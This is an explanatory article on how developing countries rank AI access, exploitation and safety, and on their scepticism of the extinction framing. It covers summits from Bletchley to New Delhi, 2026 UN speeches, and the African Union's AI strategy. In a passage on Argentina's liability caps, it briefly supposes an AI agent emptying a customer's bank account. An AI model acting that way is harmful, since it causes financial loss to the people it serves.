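# Global South Priorities in AI Governance and Skepticism of the Extinction Framing

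## What the Global South and the extinction framing mean

AI governance is the body of laws, technical standards, international agreements and company rules that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Since 2023, governments have argued publicly about what it should address first. Many governments in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean, along with scholars and civil society groups there, prioritize the practical ability to use and build AI and the terms on which foreign companies take data and hire workers in their countries. Much of the Western discussion has started from the worry that very advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Some Southern critics consider this a distraction that suits rich states and AI companies. Other Southern researchers and officials share the worry and object mainly to having so small a part in the response.

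### A label with blurred edges

"Global South" means the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific, grouped by political and economic position rather than latitude. According to *A Closer Look at the Global South* (Hogan and Patrick, 2024), the American activist Carl Oglesby probably coined the term in 1969 to describe countries under the economic and political dominance of the North. In 1980 a commission led by Willy Brandt, the former West German chancellor, published a report whose cover map had a line separating North America, Europe, Japan, Australia and New Zealand from nearly all other countries.

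Statisticians still divide countries in much the same way. *Country classification*, from the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, defines the developing economies broadly as Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia without Israel, Japan and South Korea, and Oceania without Australia and New Zealand. Each state decides for itself whether to belong to the group, so growing rich does not push a country out. The UN's *World Economic Situation and Prospects 2026* lists China, India and Singapore as developing economies, and UNCTAD also counts the oil-rich Gulf monarchies as developing.

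China and India are awkward members of the Global South when it comes to AI. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), the policy researcher Chinasa Okolo and the Nigerian lawyer Mubarak Raji put China's share of the world's AI patents at 69.7%, against 14.2% for the United States. They also describe India as having significant AI capabilities. The two countries compete for leadership of the South, and Hogan and Patrick note that some analysts now speak of a "South of the global South", meaning the smaller and poorer countries that China and India overshadow.

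Income differences within the group are as wide as those between it and the North. Hogan and Patrick put Burundi's annual output per person at $259, 3.9% of Colombia's. An earlier essay, *The Term “Global South” Is Surging. It Should Be Retired* (Patrick and Huggins, 2023), compared Malaysia, at $28,150 per person after adjustment for local prices, with Zambia, at $3,250. Politics varies just as much. Southern countries range from 1 for Syria and South Sudan to 96 for Uruguay on Freedom House's scale of political rights and civil liberties. When the UN General Assembly voted on a demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, more than 60% of the group sided with Ukraine and about a third abstained.

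Patrick was less dismissive in the later essay, where he and Hogan defend the term as an organising principle for countries that share a grievance about the world order. A United Nations vote supports them. In December 2022 the General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for a "New International Economic Order", a programme that developing countries first put forward in the 1970s. The vote split almost exactly along Brandt's line, with only Türkiye abstaining. So the label predicts votes about the economic order far better than votes about a war. AI governance touches on both economics and security, and countries that share a complaint about who owns the technology may still disagree about how dangerous it is.

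Some authors prefer "Global Majority" to "Global South". Okolo and Raji apply it to countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation and whose communities others have labelled ethnic minorities. The writer Rosemary Campbell-Stephens, in an interview with the participation consultancy Missions Publiques (*Let's tap into overlooked or underestimated knowledge from the Global majority*), uses the phrase primarily for people rather than states. For her, it reflects the fact that most human beings are not white or European, so it includes Black and Asian Londoners as well as Kenyans. The British commentator Sunder Katwala objects, in *Apparently I’m part of the ‘global majority’, now* (2024), that so broad a category erases distinct heritages. In writing about AI, the two terms usually refer to nearly the same countries, but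 "Global Majority" emphasises race and numbers, while "Global South" emphasises economic position.

### Existential and catastrophic risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the standard vocabulary. *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential, and *Existential Risk* (2013) keeps both halves of the definition. Extinction is therefore only one kind of existential catastrophe. Another would be a world in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future to a machine or to a tyranny that cannot be overthrown.

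Bostrom contrasted such risks with "endurable" ones, from which humanity as a whole recovers, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade. Bostrom added that such events could still be terminal for persecuted groups. Because this definition of existential risk concerns humanity as a whole, a disaster can destroy an entire people without counting as existential.

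Catastrophic risk is a wider term than existential risk and covers any very large harm, such as mass deaths or the collapse of essential systems, whether or not humanity survives. An engineered pandemic that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic but very likely not existential. The distinction matters in diplomacy because a government may consider extinction far-fetched and still want protection against AI-assisted pandemics or attacks on power grids.

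The extinction framing means presenting the chance that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity as the main reason to govern AI. Someone can believe this existential risk is real and still reject the framing because they think surveillance, fraud or monopoly is already reason enough.

### From one sentence to a summit

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent scientists, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Supporters and critics of the statement have since drawn opposite conclusions from the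 fact that executives of companies building AI signed a warning about it.

In their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction* (2023), the organisers said they hoped to move existential risk from AI "further into the overton window", the range of opinions that the public treats as acceptable. The one-sentence statement was milder than the extinction framing because it compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war but did not claim that extinction should come before AI's other harms. A short preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported the same day, acknowledged that experts and others were discussing "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI."

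Heads of government took up the warning within months. In September, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, cited it in the annual State of the Union speech and proposed a global panel on AI modelled on the UN's climate science panel (ANSA, 2023). In October, the British prime minister quoted the warning in full in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), but with heavy qualifications. Sunak said that loss of control belonged to the most unlikely cases, that some experts thought it would never happen, and that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. He argued for acting because the consequences would be grave if it did happen and because the developers themselves were giving the warning.

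In the same speech, Sunak announced a summit at Bletchley Park the following week. Britain was inviting civil society, the leading AI companies and the countries "most advanced in using" AI. He defended inviting China by arguing that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power. The attending countries and organisations would nominate the members of a proposed expert panel on the state of AI science. Selecting countries by their AI capability left most poor countries out of both the summit and the panel.

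### What the Bletchley signatories agreed

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). UNCTAD classes nearly half of the twenty-eight as developing countries: Brazil, Chile, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Only three of the signatories are African, and none are from the Caribbean or the Pacific islands.

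The words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear in the Declaration. It covers "frontier" AI, which the signatories define as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, and some narrower systems that could cause comparable harm. They see "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from these models' most significant capabilities. They trace the danger to deliberate misuse and problems of control, and are most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also call bias, privacy and human rights protection "critically important". Brazil and Kenya therefore endorsed a statement about catastrophic risk, and their signatures are weak evidence that either government accepted the extinction framing.

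In the one passage on developing countries, the signatories note the importance of "bridging the digital divide" and *welcome* policies that others might adopt to help these countries strengthen their AI capacity and use AI for sustainable growth. Their language on frontier risk is stronger. They *resolve* to intensify cooperation and support an international research network, and they set an agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and national policies to meet them. The text assigns no money, institution or deadline to expanding access to AI.

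The second day was smaller. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including Amazon Web Services and xAI, as participants in a session on testing new models. Singapore was the only participant from UNCTAD's developing group. China, which had signed the Declaration the day before, is not listed, and neither are India, Brazil or any African state.

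### Where governments meet, and who takes part

Summits followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The New Delhi summit was the first in a developing country. The United Nations began a parallel process and held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Several thousand people from more than 170 countries took part, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reported that Geneva will also host the next summit in the series, on 21 and 22 June 2027. Switzerland has named the participation of developing countries as one of the summit's themes.

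Summit attendance is a loose measure of influence. Okolo and Raji tally participation in the main agreements as of July 2025, and it varies widely. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, had sixteen signatories, none of them from the Global Majority. Nine Global Majority countries belonged to or adhered to the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Eight were Latin American, and Egypt was the only African one. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021 with 194 member states, including nearly all of the South. The OECD principles and the UNESCO recommendation are not binding, so Southern countries took part more widely in the voluntary agreements than in the binding treaty.

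Exclusion does not explain all of this. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the Council of Europe treaty and could have signed it, but had not done so by July 2025. A government may stay out because it had no voice, dislikes the text or has other priorities, and these reasons cannot be distinguished by counting signatures. Okolo and Raji are concerned more with who writes the agreements than with who attends. They object to a pattern in which Southern governments only observe or sign what others have drafted, and they want rotating leadership and regional working groups with real decision-making power. They also point to limited resources at home, noting that 37% of Africans were online, compared with 67% of people worldwide, and that the United States held almost half of the world's data centres.

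Southern governments have meanwhile built their own forums. In April 2023 the Commonwealth set up an AI consortium led by Rwanda. That October, the month before the Bletchley summit, Chile hosted a ministerial summit at which Latin American and Caribbean governments produced the Santiago Declaration on AI ethics. In April 2025 Rwanda hosted the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali, which drew more than 2,000 delegates from almost 100 countries. Of the African Union's 55 members, 49 endorsed the resulting declaration, which came with a proposal for a $60 billion fund. The summit's seven themes were people, infrastructure, data, models, applications, entrepreneurship and governance, and none was devoted to frontier safety.

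### The positions in the debate

Many developing-country governments put access first. They want electricity, connectivity, data, skills, affordable models and compute (the specialised chips and data centres that AI runs on). They also ask for help building the skills, infrastructure and institutions to use and oversee AI, which the UN calls capacity-building. The African Union sees AI as a means of development and has drawn up its own list of risks, including electronic waste, job losses and the erosion of African cultures.

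Theorists of data colonialism argue that taking data from people's lives for profit continues the colonial taking of land and resources. Writers on digital colonialism see colonial power in foreign control of a country's software, hardware and networks. Data workers, who label data, rate models' answers and moderate content, demand that the companies that depend on them pay and protect them better.

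Critics of the extinction framing argue that it serves the interests of wealthy states and Western AI companies. Other Southern researchers and governments want catastrophic risk addressed and want a say in how this is done.

Supporters of pacing want to slow or stage the development of frontier AI so that safeguards can keep up. Opponents fear gatekeeping, in which a few states or companies use safety rules to decide who else may have the technology. Many of these opponents put their hopes in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with enough hardware can download and run.

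## Why developing-country governments put access to AI first

Governments that put access first base their argument on risk as well as growth. They reason that AI could speed up development, but that a few countries hold most of what it takes to build and run it. Countries that adopt AI late fall further behind, because skills, data and companies accumulate where people already use it. These governments therefore see exclusion as the gravest risk for a poor country, and argue that rules that slow the spread of AI to reduce other dangers make exclusion more likely.

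LaForge (2024), a policy analyst at the American think tank New America, wrote in *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* that countries with advanced AI industries worry mainly about misuse, which includes weapons, disinformation and loss of human control. Developing countries, in LaForge's account, worry more about "missed use", meaning gains in farming, health and education that never arrive. The term came from outside the developing world, but ministers from countries including Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of the Congo made much the same point in 2026.

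How much a country loses by missing out on AI depends on how much it would have gained, and forecasts of that gain vary widely. The World Bank has said that AI could let developing countries achieve a century's worth of development in a decade. The International Monetary Fund estimates that AI could make Sub-Saharan Africa's economy about 4% larger over the next decade, according to a Reuters report in Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). That is about 0.4 percentage points of extra growth a year, a worthwhile gain but far smaller than the one the World Bank describes. Both institutions attach conditions to their forecasts. The World Bank's forecast depends on countries first closing their gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills, so it assumes that governments have already solved much of the access problem.

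Economists have also doubted that the gains would reach poor countries. In a World Economic Forum survey of more than 60 chief economists at the end of 2023, which LaForge cites, nearly all expected AI to raise productivity in high-income countries within five years. Only half expected the same for low-income countries, and six in ten thought AI would widen the divide between North and South. These opinions predate the AI agents of 2026, but they are close to what the governments that put access first believe.

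### Electricity, chips and languages

Using AI takes electricity, an internet connection and some kind of computer. Nearly four billion people, half the world, lack these basics, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) summarises a brief by the UN's scientific panel on AI, which counts only people who are offline and puts them at about two billion, or 24% of the world's population in 2026. If both counts are right, roughly two billion people are online but lack something else they need to use AI, so laying more cable would not be enough for them.

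Computing power is harder to get than an internet connection. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but less than 1% of its data centres, while the United States has almost half. In *Inclusion, données, expertises*, Camara takes the African figure from a UN scientific report on the continent's growing dependence. Both data-centre figures count buildings regardless of size, so they are only rough guides to computing power.

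Larger developing countries are investing in their own computing capacity. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, India reported 38,000 graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work, in service and another 24,000 to come, according to Digital Watch's *Global Vision for AI Impact and Governance Morning Session Part 1*. Even all 62,000 would be about one chip for every 23,000 Indians. Kazakhstan announced an AI hub with a one-gigawatt data centre, which would draw about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. Most governments that complain about exclusion could not consider a project that large.

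Investment and model development have been at least as concentrated as computing hardware. LaForge's figures are now old, but they show where countries stood when today's race began. Private investors put $335 billion into American AI companies between 2013 and 2023, three times as much as into Chinese ones and thirty times as much as into Indian ones. The American firm Nvidia held as much as 95% of the market for AI chips. Developers in the United States, Western Europe or China had made 101 of the 109 most important machine-learning models. LaForge, who doesn't count China as part of the Global South in this tally, found only two models from a Southern country, both Egyptian. If China is counted, the South includes one of the two leading AI powers but has very little AI capacity outside it.

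Better electricity supply and more chips would not remove the language barrier. According to Boechat, the UN panel's researchers warn that models perform considerably worse in many African languages than in English or French. Microsoft found that countries where most people speak "low-resource" languages, those with little digital text for a model to learn from, use AI less even after adjustment for income and internet access. Malawi and Laos are its examples. This is a correlation, and such countries differ from their neighbours in other ways, but language is a plausible explanation because a farmer gains little from an assistant that cannot understand a question in Chichewa.

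Some governments are trying to fix this through partnerships with foreign companies. In September 2026, Morocco's digital ministry and Mistral AI, a Paris-based developer, announced two tools that recognise Arabic dialects, including Moroccan Darija, and transcribe speech in Arabic, French and English. The tools give Moroccans a service in the language they speak at home, although the model remains Mistral's.

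### Are latecomers falling further behind?

The most quoted measure of the access gap is the share of working-age people who use generative AI, which produces text, images or code. According to the UN panel's brief, this share was 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South between April and June 2026. Boechat does not say where the panel got these numbers, but they fit a series that Microsoft publishes, so they probably come from Microsoft. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* gives the figures for the second half of 2025, and Microsoft (2026) gives those for the first quarter of 2026.

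| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North's rate as a multiple of the South's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January to March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April to June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Whether the South is falling behind depends on how the gap is measured, as the last two columns show. The gap in percentage points has grown in each period, and Microsoft describes it as a widening divide. The ratio has barely moved, because adoption in the South is growing at nearly the same proportional pace as in the North, from a much lower base. In the latest quarter, the South's adoption rate grew by about 5% and the North's by just under 5%, though a difference that small could come from rounding.

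The measure is rough. According to Digital Today, Microsoft takes anonymised usage data from its own products and adjusts it for market shares of devices and operating systems, internet penetration and population. The result is the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. Someone who asked a chatbot one question counts as much as a programmer who worked with one all day. The estimates are probably least reliable for countries where most people go online by phone and seldom use Microsoft products, and many of those countries are poor.

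Averages for North and South also hide how closely AI use follows income. The United Arab Emirates, which UNCTAD counts as a developing economy, leads Microsoft's ranking, with 70.1% of its working-age population using AI. The United States is 21st, with 31.3%. Some of the least developed countries in Sub-Saharan Africa and Asia are below 10%, and Microsoft finds that the gap widens sharply once output per person falls under $20,000. Malawi and the Emirates can both speak for the Global South at a summit, but exclusion from AI is a real prospect for Malawi and seems unlikely for the Emirates.

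Usage rates do not show whether a late start does lasting damage, because they do not measure the build-up of skills, data and companies. Some evidence suggests that a country can catch up. South Korea, Thailand and Japan made the largest gains in the first quarter of 2026, which Microsoft partly credits to improvements in how models handle Asian languages. If that is right, developers can shrink a gap fairly quickly by improving a model in the languages people speak. It is less certain that they will do so for languages whose speakers have little money to spend, which is one reason governments do not want to leave access to the market.

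### The New Delhi summit

The series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park with Britain's AI Safety Summit. India hosted the fourth, which it called the AI Impact Summit, and changed the focus. The move away from "safety" had started a year earlier with France's AI Action Summit in Paris, but India had a fuller case for it.

India's Permanent Mission to the UN made this case in advance in a statement. It proposed judging AI by whether it improves healthcare for poor people, helps farmers manage climate risk and improves schools and public services, or widens the inequalities that governments are trying to reduce. It argued that the needs of emerging and developing economies must shape AI because these economies will have most of its future users, produce most of the data and see most of the deployment. Britain had chosen its guests at Bletchley partly by their AI capability. By India's reasoning,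 poor countries have the strongest claim to a seat because where people will use AI matters more than who builds it.

UN Secretary-General Guterres endorsed the change of perspective. In *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, he said that AI's future "cannot be decided by a handful of countries" or left to a few billionaires, and announced the appointment of 40 experts to the UN's new scientific panel. He also warned that many countries risk exclusion from the AI era unless someone invests in them, South Asian Herald (2026) reported. Beyond access to other people's systems, several heads of government wanted "sovereign" capabilities, meaning their own compute, data and foundation models, according to Digital Watch's *Global Vision for AI Impact and Governance Morning Session Part 2*. Brazil argued that only the United Nations could provide inclusive governance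 that served development.

The New Delhi summit adopted a Delhi Declaration. India's Permanent Mission to the UN later told the General Assembly about the parts it considered important: inclusive, equitable and development-oriented governance, narrower digital divides, stronger capacity-building and full participation by the Global South. Its account gave no funding or dates for these aims. According to India, help for developing countries was marginal at the Bletchley summit and central at New Delhi. However, India was speaking in a debate about the UN's development work, so it had good reason to emphasise the parts on development.

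India still includes safety in its position, but in a different role. At Bletchley, safety had mainly been a reason to watch the developers of the strongest models. In another statement to the UN, the Permanent Mission of India asked for "compute, data, skills, and safety" to reach every country, treating safety as one more good that poor countries lack and ought to receive. This would offer little reassurance to someone who fears loss of control over the strongest models, because giving Malawi better safeguards does not restrain a laboratory in California.

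India has linked access and safety more closely in cyber defence. A government speech published by the Embassy of India, Kathmandu, presents frontier models as tools of cyber defence. The speaker argues that no country can be secure in cyberspace unless all are, so access to such models should be broad and developers should build safety in from the start. On this view, restricting a powerful model to keep it from people who would misuse it also leaves hospitals and power grids elsewhere undefended. But the speaker asks for access on behalf of "democratic nations", a condition that would exclude much of the Global South if applied strictly.

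### The General Assembly in September 2026

At the UN's annual debate in New York that September, 128 delegations raised AI, out of 194 speakers, by the count of Khalilur Rahman, the Bangladeshi foreign minister who presided over the Assembly. Only five had done so four years earlier. allAfrica's *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026) reported that more delegations discussed AI than climate change or human rights. Not all 128 can be read as requests for access, because Rahman counted every delegation that mentioned AI, whether in hope or in alarm, and Reuters linked the new interest partly to several recent AI safety breaches and warnings from leading researchers.

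Nigeria rejected fear of AI most bluntly. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia", Vice President Kashim Shettima told the UN General Assembly on 24 September, delivering President Bola Tinubu's statement. He compared AI to a knife, which can kill in an attacker's hands and save a life in a surgeon's. People can use AI to wage war or to transform healthcare, schools and farming, he argued, and much of the anxiety about it reflects distrust between nations (Premium Times, *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)*, 2026). He then listed Nigeria's investments in broadband, digital public infrastructure and research institutes, and invited the world to work with the country's young people.

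The knife comparison fits misuse, where the harm depends on who holds the tool. It does not cover the problems of control that the Bletchley signatories also named, in which a system does something that neither its makers nor its users intended. The charge of paranoia also fits poorly with the rest of Shettima's speech. A few paragraphs later he warned that no country can fully protect itself from dangers beyond its borders, and he named cyberattacks among the threats that exploit gaps between national responses. A government that believes this has reason to care how other countries supervise their most capable AI.

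The prime ministers of Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of Congo both warned of an AI divide in speeches collected in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026). "We do not want today's digital divide to become tomorrow's artificial intelligence divide", said Bangladesh's Tarique Rahman, who asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access to modern technologies. Congo's Judith Suminwa Tuluka backed a proposed fund for capacity-building and linked AI's infrastructure to critical minerals such as cobalt. Her remark was a reminder that Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, already supplies the industry from which it feels shut out. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, also linked AI to minerals and called for more mineral processing and technological development in Africa.

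Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, went further at a Security Council session on AI. She said developing countries cannot be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" and should not simply receive standards that they had little part in writing. Malaysia already hosts many data centres, and IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026) reports that its foreign minister, Mohamad Hasan, told the Assembly that the South must not become a place to put them while others take the decisions. These governments therefore want access to include building AI systems and helping to write the rules, not just subscribing to foreign chatbots or hosting foreign companies' data centres.

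India argued for national models at the UN General Assembly, where its external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" with its own models and deployment plans. He also promised to make AI part of India's partnerships with the South. According to IANS's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026), he warned that misuse of AI could sharpen bias and weaken mutual respect, and said that a technology that had promised hope had also become a source of anxiety. Hindustan Times' *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026) reported that a few days earlier he had chaired a meeting of "like-minded" Southern countries, where the message was that AI must not create new divides. India is better placed than nearly any other Southern country to build its own models, but a state with almost no data centres gains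 little from a right to national models unless somebody helps to pay for them.

Argentina's President Javier Milei opposed regulating AI before it causes harm, for reasons that had little to do with development. He argued that letting governments control innovation gives some people the power to limit what everyone else may create. Argentina would instead commit not to regulate pre-emptively, limit the liability of companies that operate with AI agents, and offer tax incentives. The day before, Türkiye's President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had asked for a UN convention on AI, which is close to the opposite approach. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted rules that every state had a chance to shape. Pakistan took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned against gatekeeping.

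A government can therefore put access first and still want binding international rules. Of these speakers, only Milei argued against regulation as such. Even Nigeria, which rejected fear of AI, did not oppose laws on it. Contempt for AI risk also came from outside the Global South that week, when US President Donald Trump called such concerns a "hoax".

### When access brings harm

Access to AI can do harm if nobody checks the imported systems, as some people in developing countries have warned. In Rwanda's The New Times, a senior state attorney at the justice ministry described how such systems might misjudge people. A credit model trained on Western habits could refuse a West African family a loan for a funeral because it treats that spending as irresponsible. Software built around Western names may reject Tuareg people who use a single name or a clan identifier. The Kinyarwanda word *gukora*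 ordinarily means "to work", but it was also a euphemism for killing in the 1994 genocide, and a system that missed this could badly misread testimony. The attorney considers these immediate, practical problems, though the article names no particular system or victim. It concludes that a fair digital future requires "agency" as well as access.

Governments can reasonably reply that testing a model in Kinyarwanda takes Kinyarwanda speakers with technical training, local data and some computing power, which are the same things they want when they ask for access. A ministry that has none of them must rely on the vendor's claims. A country can follow the UN panel's advice to test models in local languages and dialects before public services adopt them only if it has people able to run the tests.

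The reply holds only if governments spend some of their new capacity on oversight, and they can cite "development" as a respectable reason not to. Jaishankar has described responsible AI, for a society like India, as home-grown tools and frameworks, guidelines, and "self-assessment protocols for innovators", according to Outlook Business' *Global South Looks Upto India and its Role in Global AI Landscape*. Self-assessment costs little and suits a country that wants many start-ups, but it lets the company that hopes to sell a product judge it first. Argentina's limited liability raises a harder problem. If an AI agent empties someone's bank account and the company's liability is capped, the customer bears any loss above the cap. Neither policy proves bad faith, and governments everywhere court investors. But Mohamad Hasan told the Assembly that developing countries should not bear the burden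 data centres place on water, energy and land while the main profits go elsewhere. Citizens can make the same complaint to their own government when it invites the data centres in or caps companies' liability.

Rich countries have weak safeguards too. Boechat reports that 83% of OECD members have a body responsible for AI in the public sector, but only 39% require a risk assessment before deployment. Northern rules would also not always improve matters in the South. LaForge warned that licensing regimes, or monitoring bodies with invasive reporting requirements, might suit Brussels or Beijing but stifle start-ups and create human rights risks in Nairobi or Brasília. A government that does not respect courts can turn an agency's power to inspect every AI company's records from a safeguard into a tool of surveillance.

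LaForge proposed an international forum to pay for both access and oversight. It would fund shared datasets and computing power, back local start-ups and design supervised settings for safety tests. The model was Gavi, the alliance that buys and distributes vaccines worldwide. A health ministry in a small country could then try out a diagnostic system on its own patients' records and in its own languages before signing a contract, which hardly any can do now.

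## How the African Union and African governments rank AI's benefits and risks

In 2024, African ministers meeting in Accra adopted the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which covers 2025 to 2030. At about sixty pages, it shows in more detail than the UN speeches of September 2026 how the continent's governments rank AI's benefits and risks. They put the benefits first, but they also list many risks, nearly all of them more immediate than human extinction.

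The work began in 2019, when a committee of ministers meeting in Egypt asked for a working group on a common African stance. UNESCO gave technical support, and the African Union (AU) consulted experts and officials online in April 2024. The resulting mission has three parts, in this order: to use AI to speed up Africa's social and economic transformation and its "cultural renaissance", to minimise the risks to African people and countries, and to build the capabilities that member states lack.

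The AU turned this mission into fifteen areas of action. Nine are about using, building or paying for AI, from farming and health services to start-ups, data centres and school curricula. Four deal mainly with harm: regulation, the integrity of information, ethics, and technical standards for safety and security. The other two concern cooperation within Africa and a larger African role in global governance. This count is a crude measure of priorities, but the order of the mission also suggests that the AU ranks AI's benefits ahead of its risks.

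The economic case for putting benefits first rests partly on inconsistent figures. The drafters quote a 2017 forecast by the accounting firm PwC that AI could add $1.5 trillion to Africa's economy, "or 6%" of its output. Elsewhere they put that output at about $3.4 trillion, which would make $1.5 trillion a gain of 44%, while 6% would be roughly $200 billion. The smaller sum is more believable because it is close to their other estimate, $110 billion to $220 billion a year if Africa captured 5% of the worldwide gains from generative AI, and not far from the IMF's forecast for Sub-Saharan Africa. The drafters concede that evidence on AI's economic and social impact in Africa is lacking.

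### The risks the AU names

The African Union groups the main risks of AI into four categories. Environmental risks are carbon emissions, the fresh water that data centres use for cooling, and electronic waste. "System-level" risks are discrimination and privacy breaches. "Structural" risks are wider gender gaps, job losses, the AI divide, and generative AI's use of other people's intellectual property. The "risks to African values" are disinformation and hate speech, election manipulation, unlawful surveillance, foreign technology that undermines national sovereignty, and systems that appropriate or misrepresent indigenous knowledge. The AI divide, which dominated the speeches in New York, is one of ten entries on the African Union's list.

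The AU often uses "safety" and "security" in the text, mostly in a sense closer to cybersecurity than to what frontier developers mean by safety. It describes a safe system as one that keeps out intruders, leaks no data, and has operators who quickly find and fix any breach. It then adds wider threats from a British government paper on frontier AI: cyberattacks and fraud, synthetic media that erode trust in public institutions, and physical danger from generative AI in critical infrastructure and military systems. It also warns that a military system could wrongly predict a conflict, leading each side to adopt a more threatening posture in response to the other.

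Some of these events could kill a great many people, so the AU covers part of what others call catastrophic risk, although the words "catastrophic" and "extinction" do not appear in its strategy. "Existential" appears once, in a recommendation that the AU Commission, the organisation's executive arm, lead Africa's part in global debates on "future planetary and existential risks of AI". The AU does not define these risks, estimate their likelihood or make anyone within Africa responsible for reducing them. It does want African-led research on AI's long-term risks to African societies, supported by fellowships and research chairs.

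The strategy treats human control over AI as a matter of human rights. In 2021, two years before the Bletchley summit, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights called on AU member states to keep AI under human control and proposed making this a principle of human rights law. The strategy cites that resolution among earlier African initiatives. People who fear a machine takeover also want human control, but the resolution bases its call on the rights in the African Charter rather than on humanity's survival.

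Several of the AU's proposed institutions could deal with severe risks if governments wanted them to. The AU plans a centre of excellence on AI safety, an annual safety conference, and an expert group on AI, peace and security. Its most ambitious proposal is an independent ethics board that would review applications from research groups before they develop "novel, large-scale AI systems" with significant effects on African societies. But the AU does not say how it would make companies outside Africa apply, and those companies build nearly all such systems.

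### What changed after the draft

The African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), dated May, contained nearly the same list of risks as the July version. It also included the remark about existential risks, but an "African Alliance on AI", a political bloc of member states, regional organisations and AU leaders, was meant to take up the subject. The July version gave the task to the AU Commission instead, which was less ambitious and probably easier because the Commission already existed.

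An annex to the draft distinguished narrow AI from "strong" AI, which could perform the full range of human cognitive tasks, and noted that no strong AI yet existed. The adopted strategy has no such passage, so it lacks the concept that most arguments about extinction depend on, though it gives the Commission a role in debates about existential risk.

The drafters also cut a more practical item, a recommendation to regulate AI-based surveillance effectively, especially where it compromises the work of groups that defend other people's rights. Unlawful surveillance stayed on the list of risks. In the same two months, the drafters changed a warning that foreign AI might undermine "democratic sovereignty" into one about "national sovereignty". Both edits suit a government that wants fewer limits on its power at home, but neither proves that this was the motive.

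Governments can cause harm themselves. *Priorities for Africa* (Tombe and Kilungu, 2026) describes how both sides used AI during Kenya's 2024 protests against new taxes. Developers built a chatbot that explained the 300-page finance bill clause by clause. Networks of accounts, many of them new, pushed pro-government hashtags with AI-generated pictures of demonstrators flying Russian flags, and the government ordered an internet shutdown. Tombe and Kilungu treat the case as state abuse of AI that weak institutions failed to prevent. More investment in AI would not fix this kind of harm, since a lack of money does not explain it.

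### Carrying out the strategy

The African Union (AU) set aside 2024 for preparation and 2025 and 2026 for governance frameworks, national strategies, fundraising and training. It plans a review in 2027 and will start the core projects only in 2028, which leaves at most three years to finish them. The AU's draft plan had a placeholder, "ZZZ million", for the cost, and the adopted version gives no total. In it, the AU proposes a financing plan, a regional fund for responsible AI and two forums on how to pay for the work. It argues that African governments and companies should provide most of the investment so that the continent controls the result. The $60 billion fund proposed at the Kigali summit in 2025 would help meet that goal if contributors provide the money.

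Member states are not required to follow the strategy. Enwereazu (2025), in *AI and Security in Africa*, expects implementation to vary with each government's political will and finds that the strategy gives too little practical detail on security. For example, it offers no detailed counterterrorism measures, although armed groups in Africa have begun to experiment with AI for propaganda.

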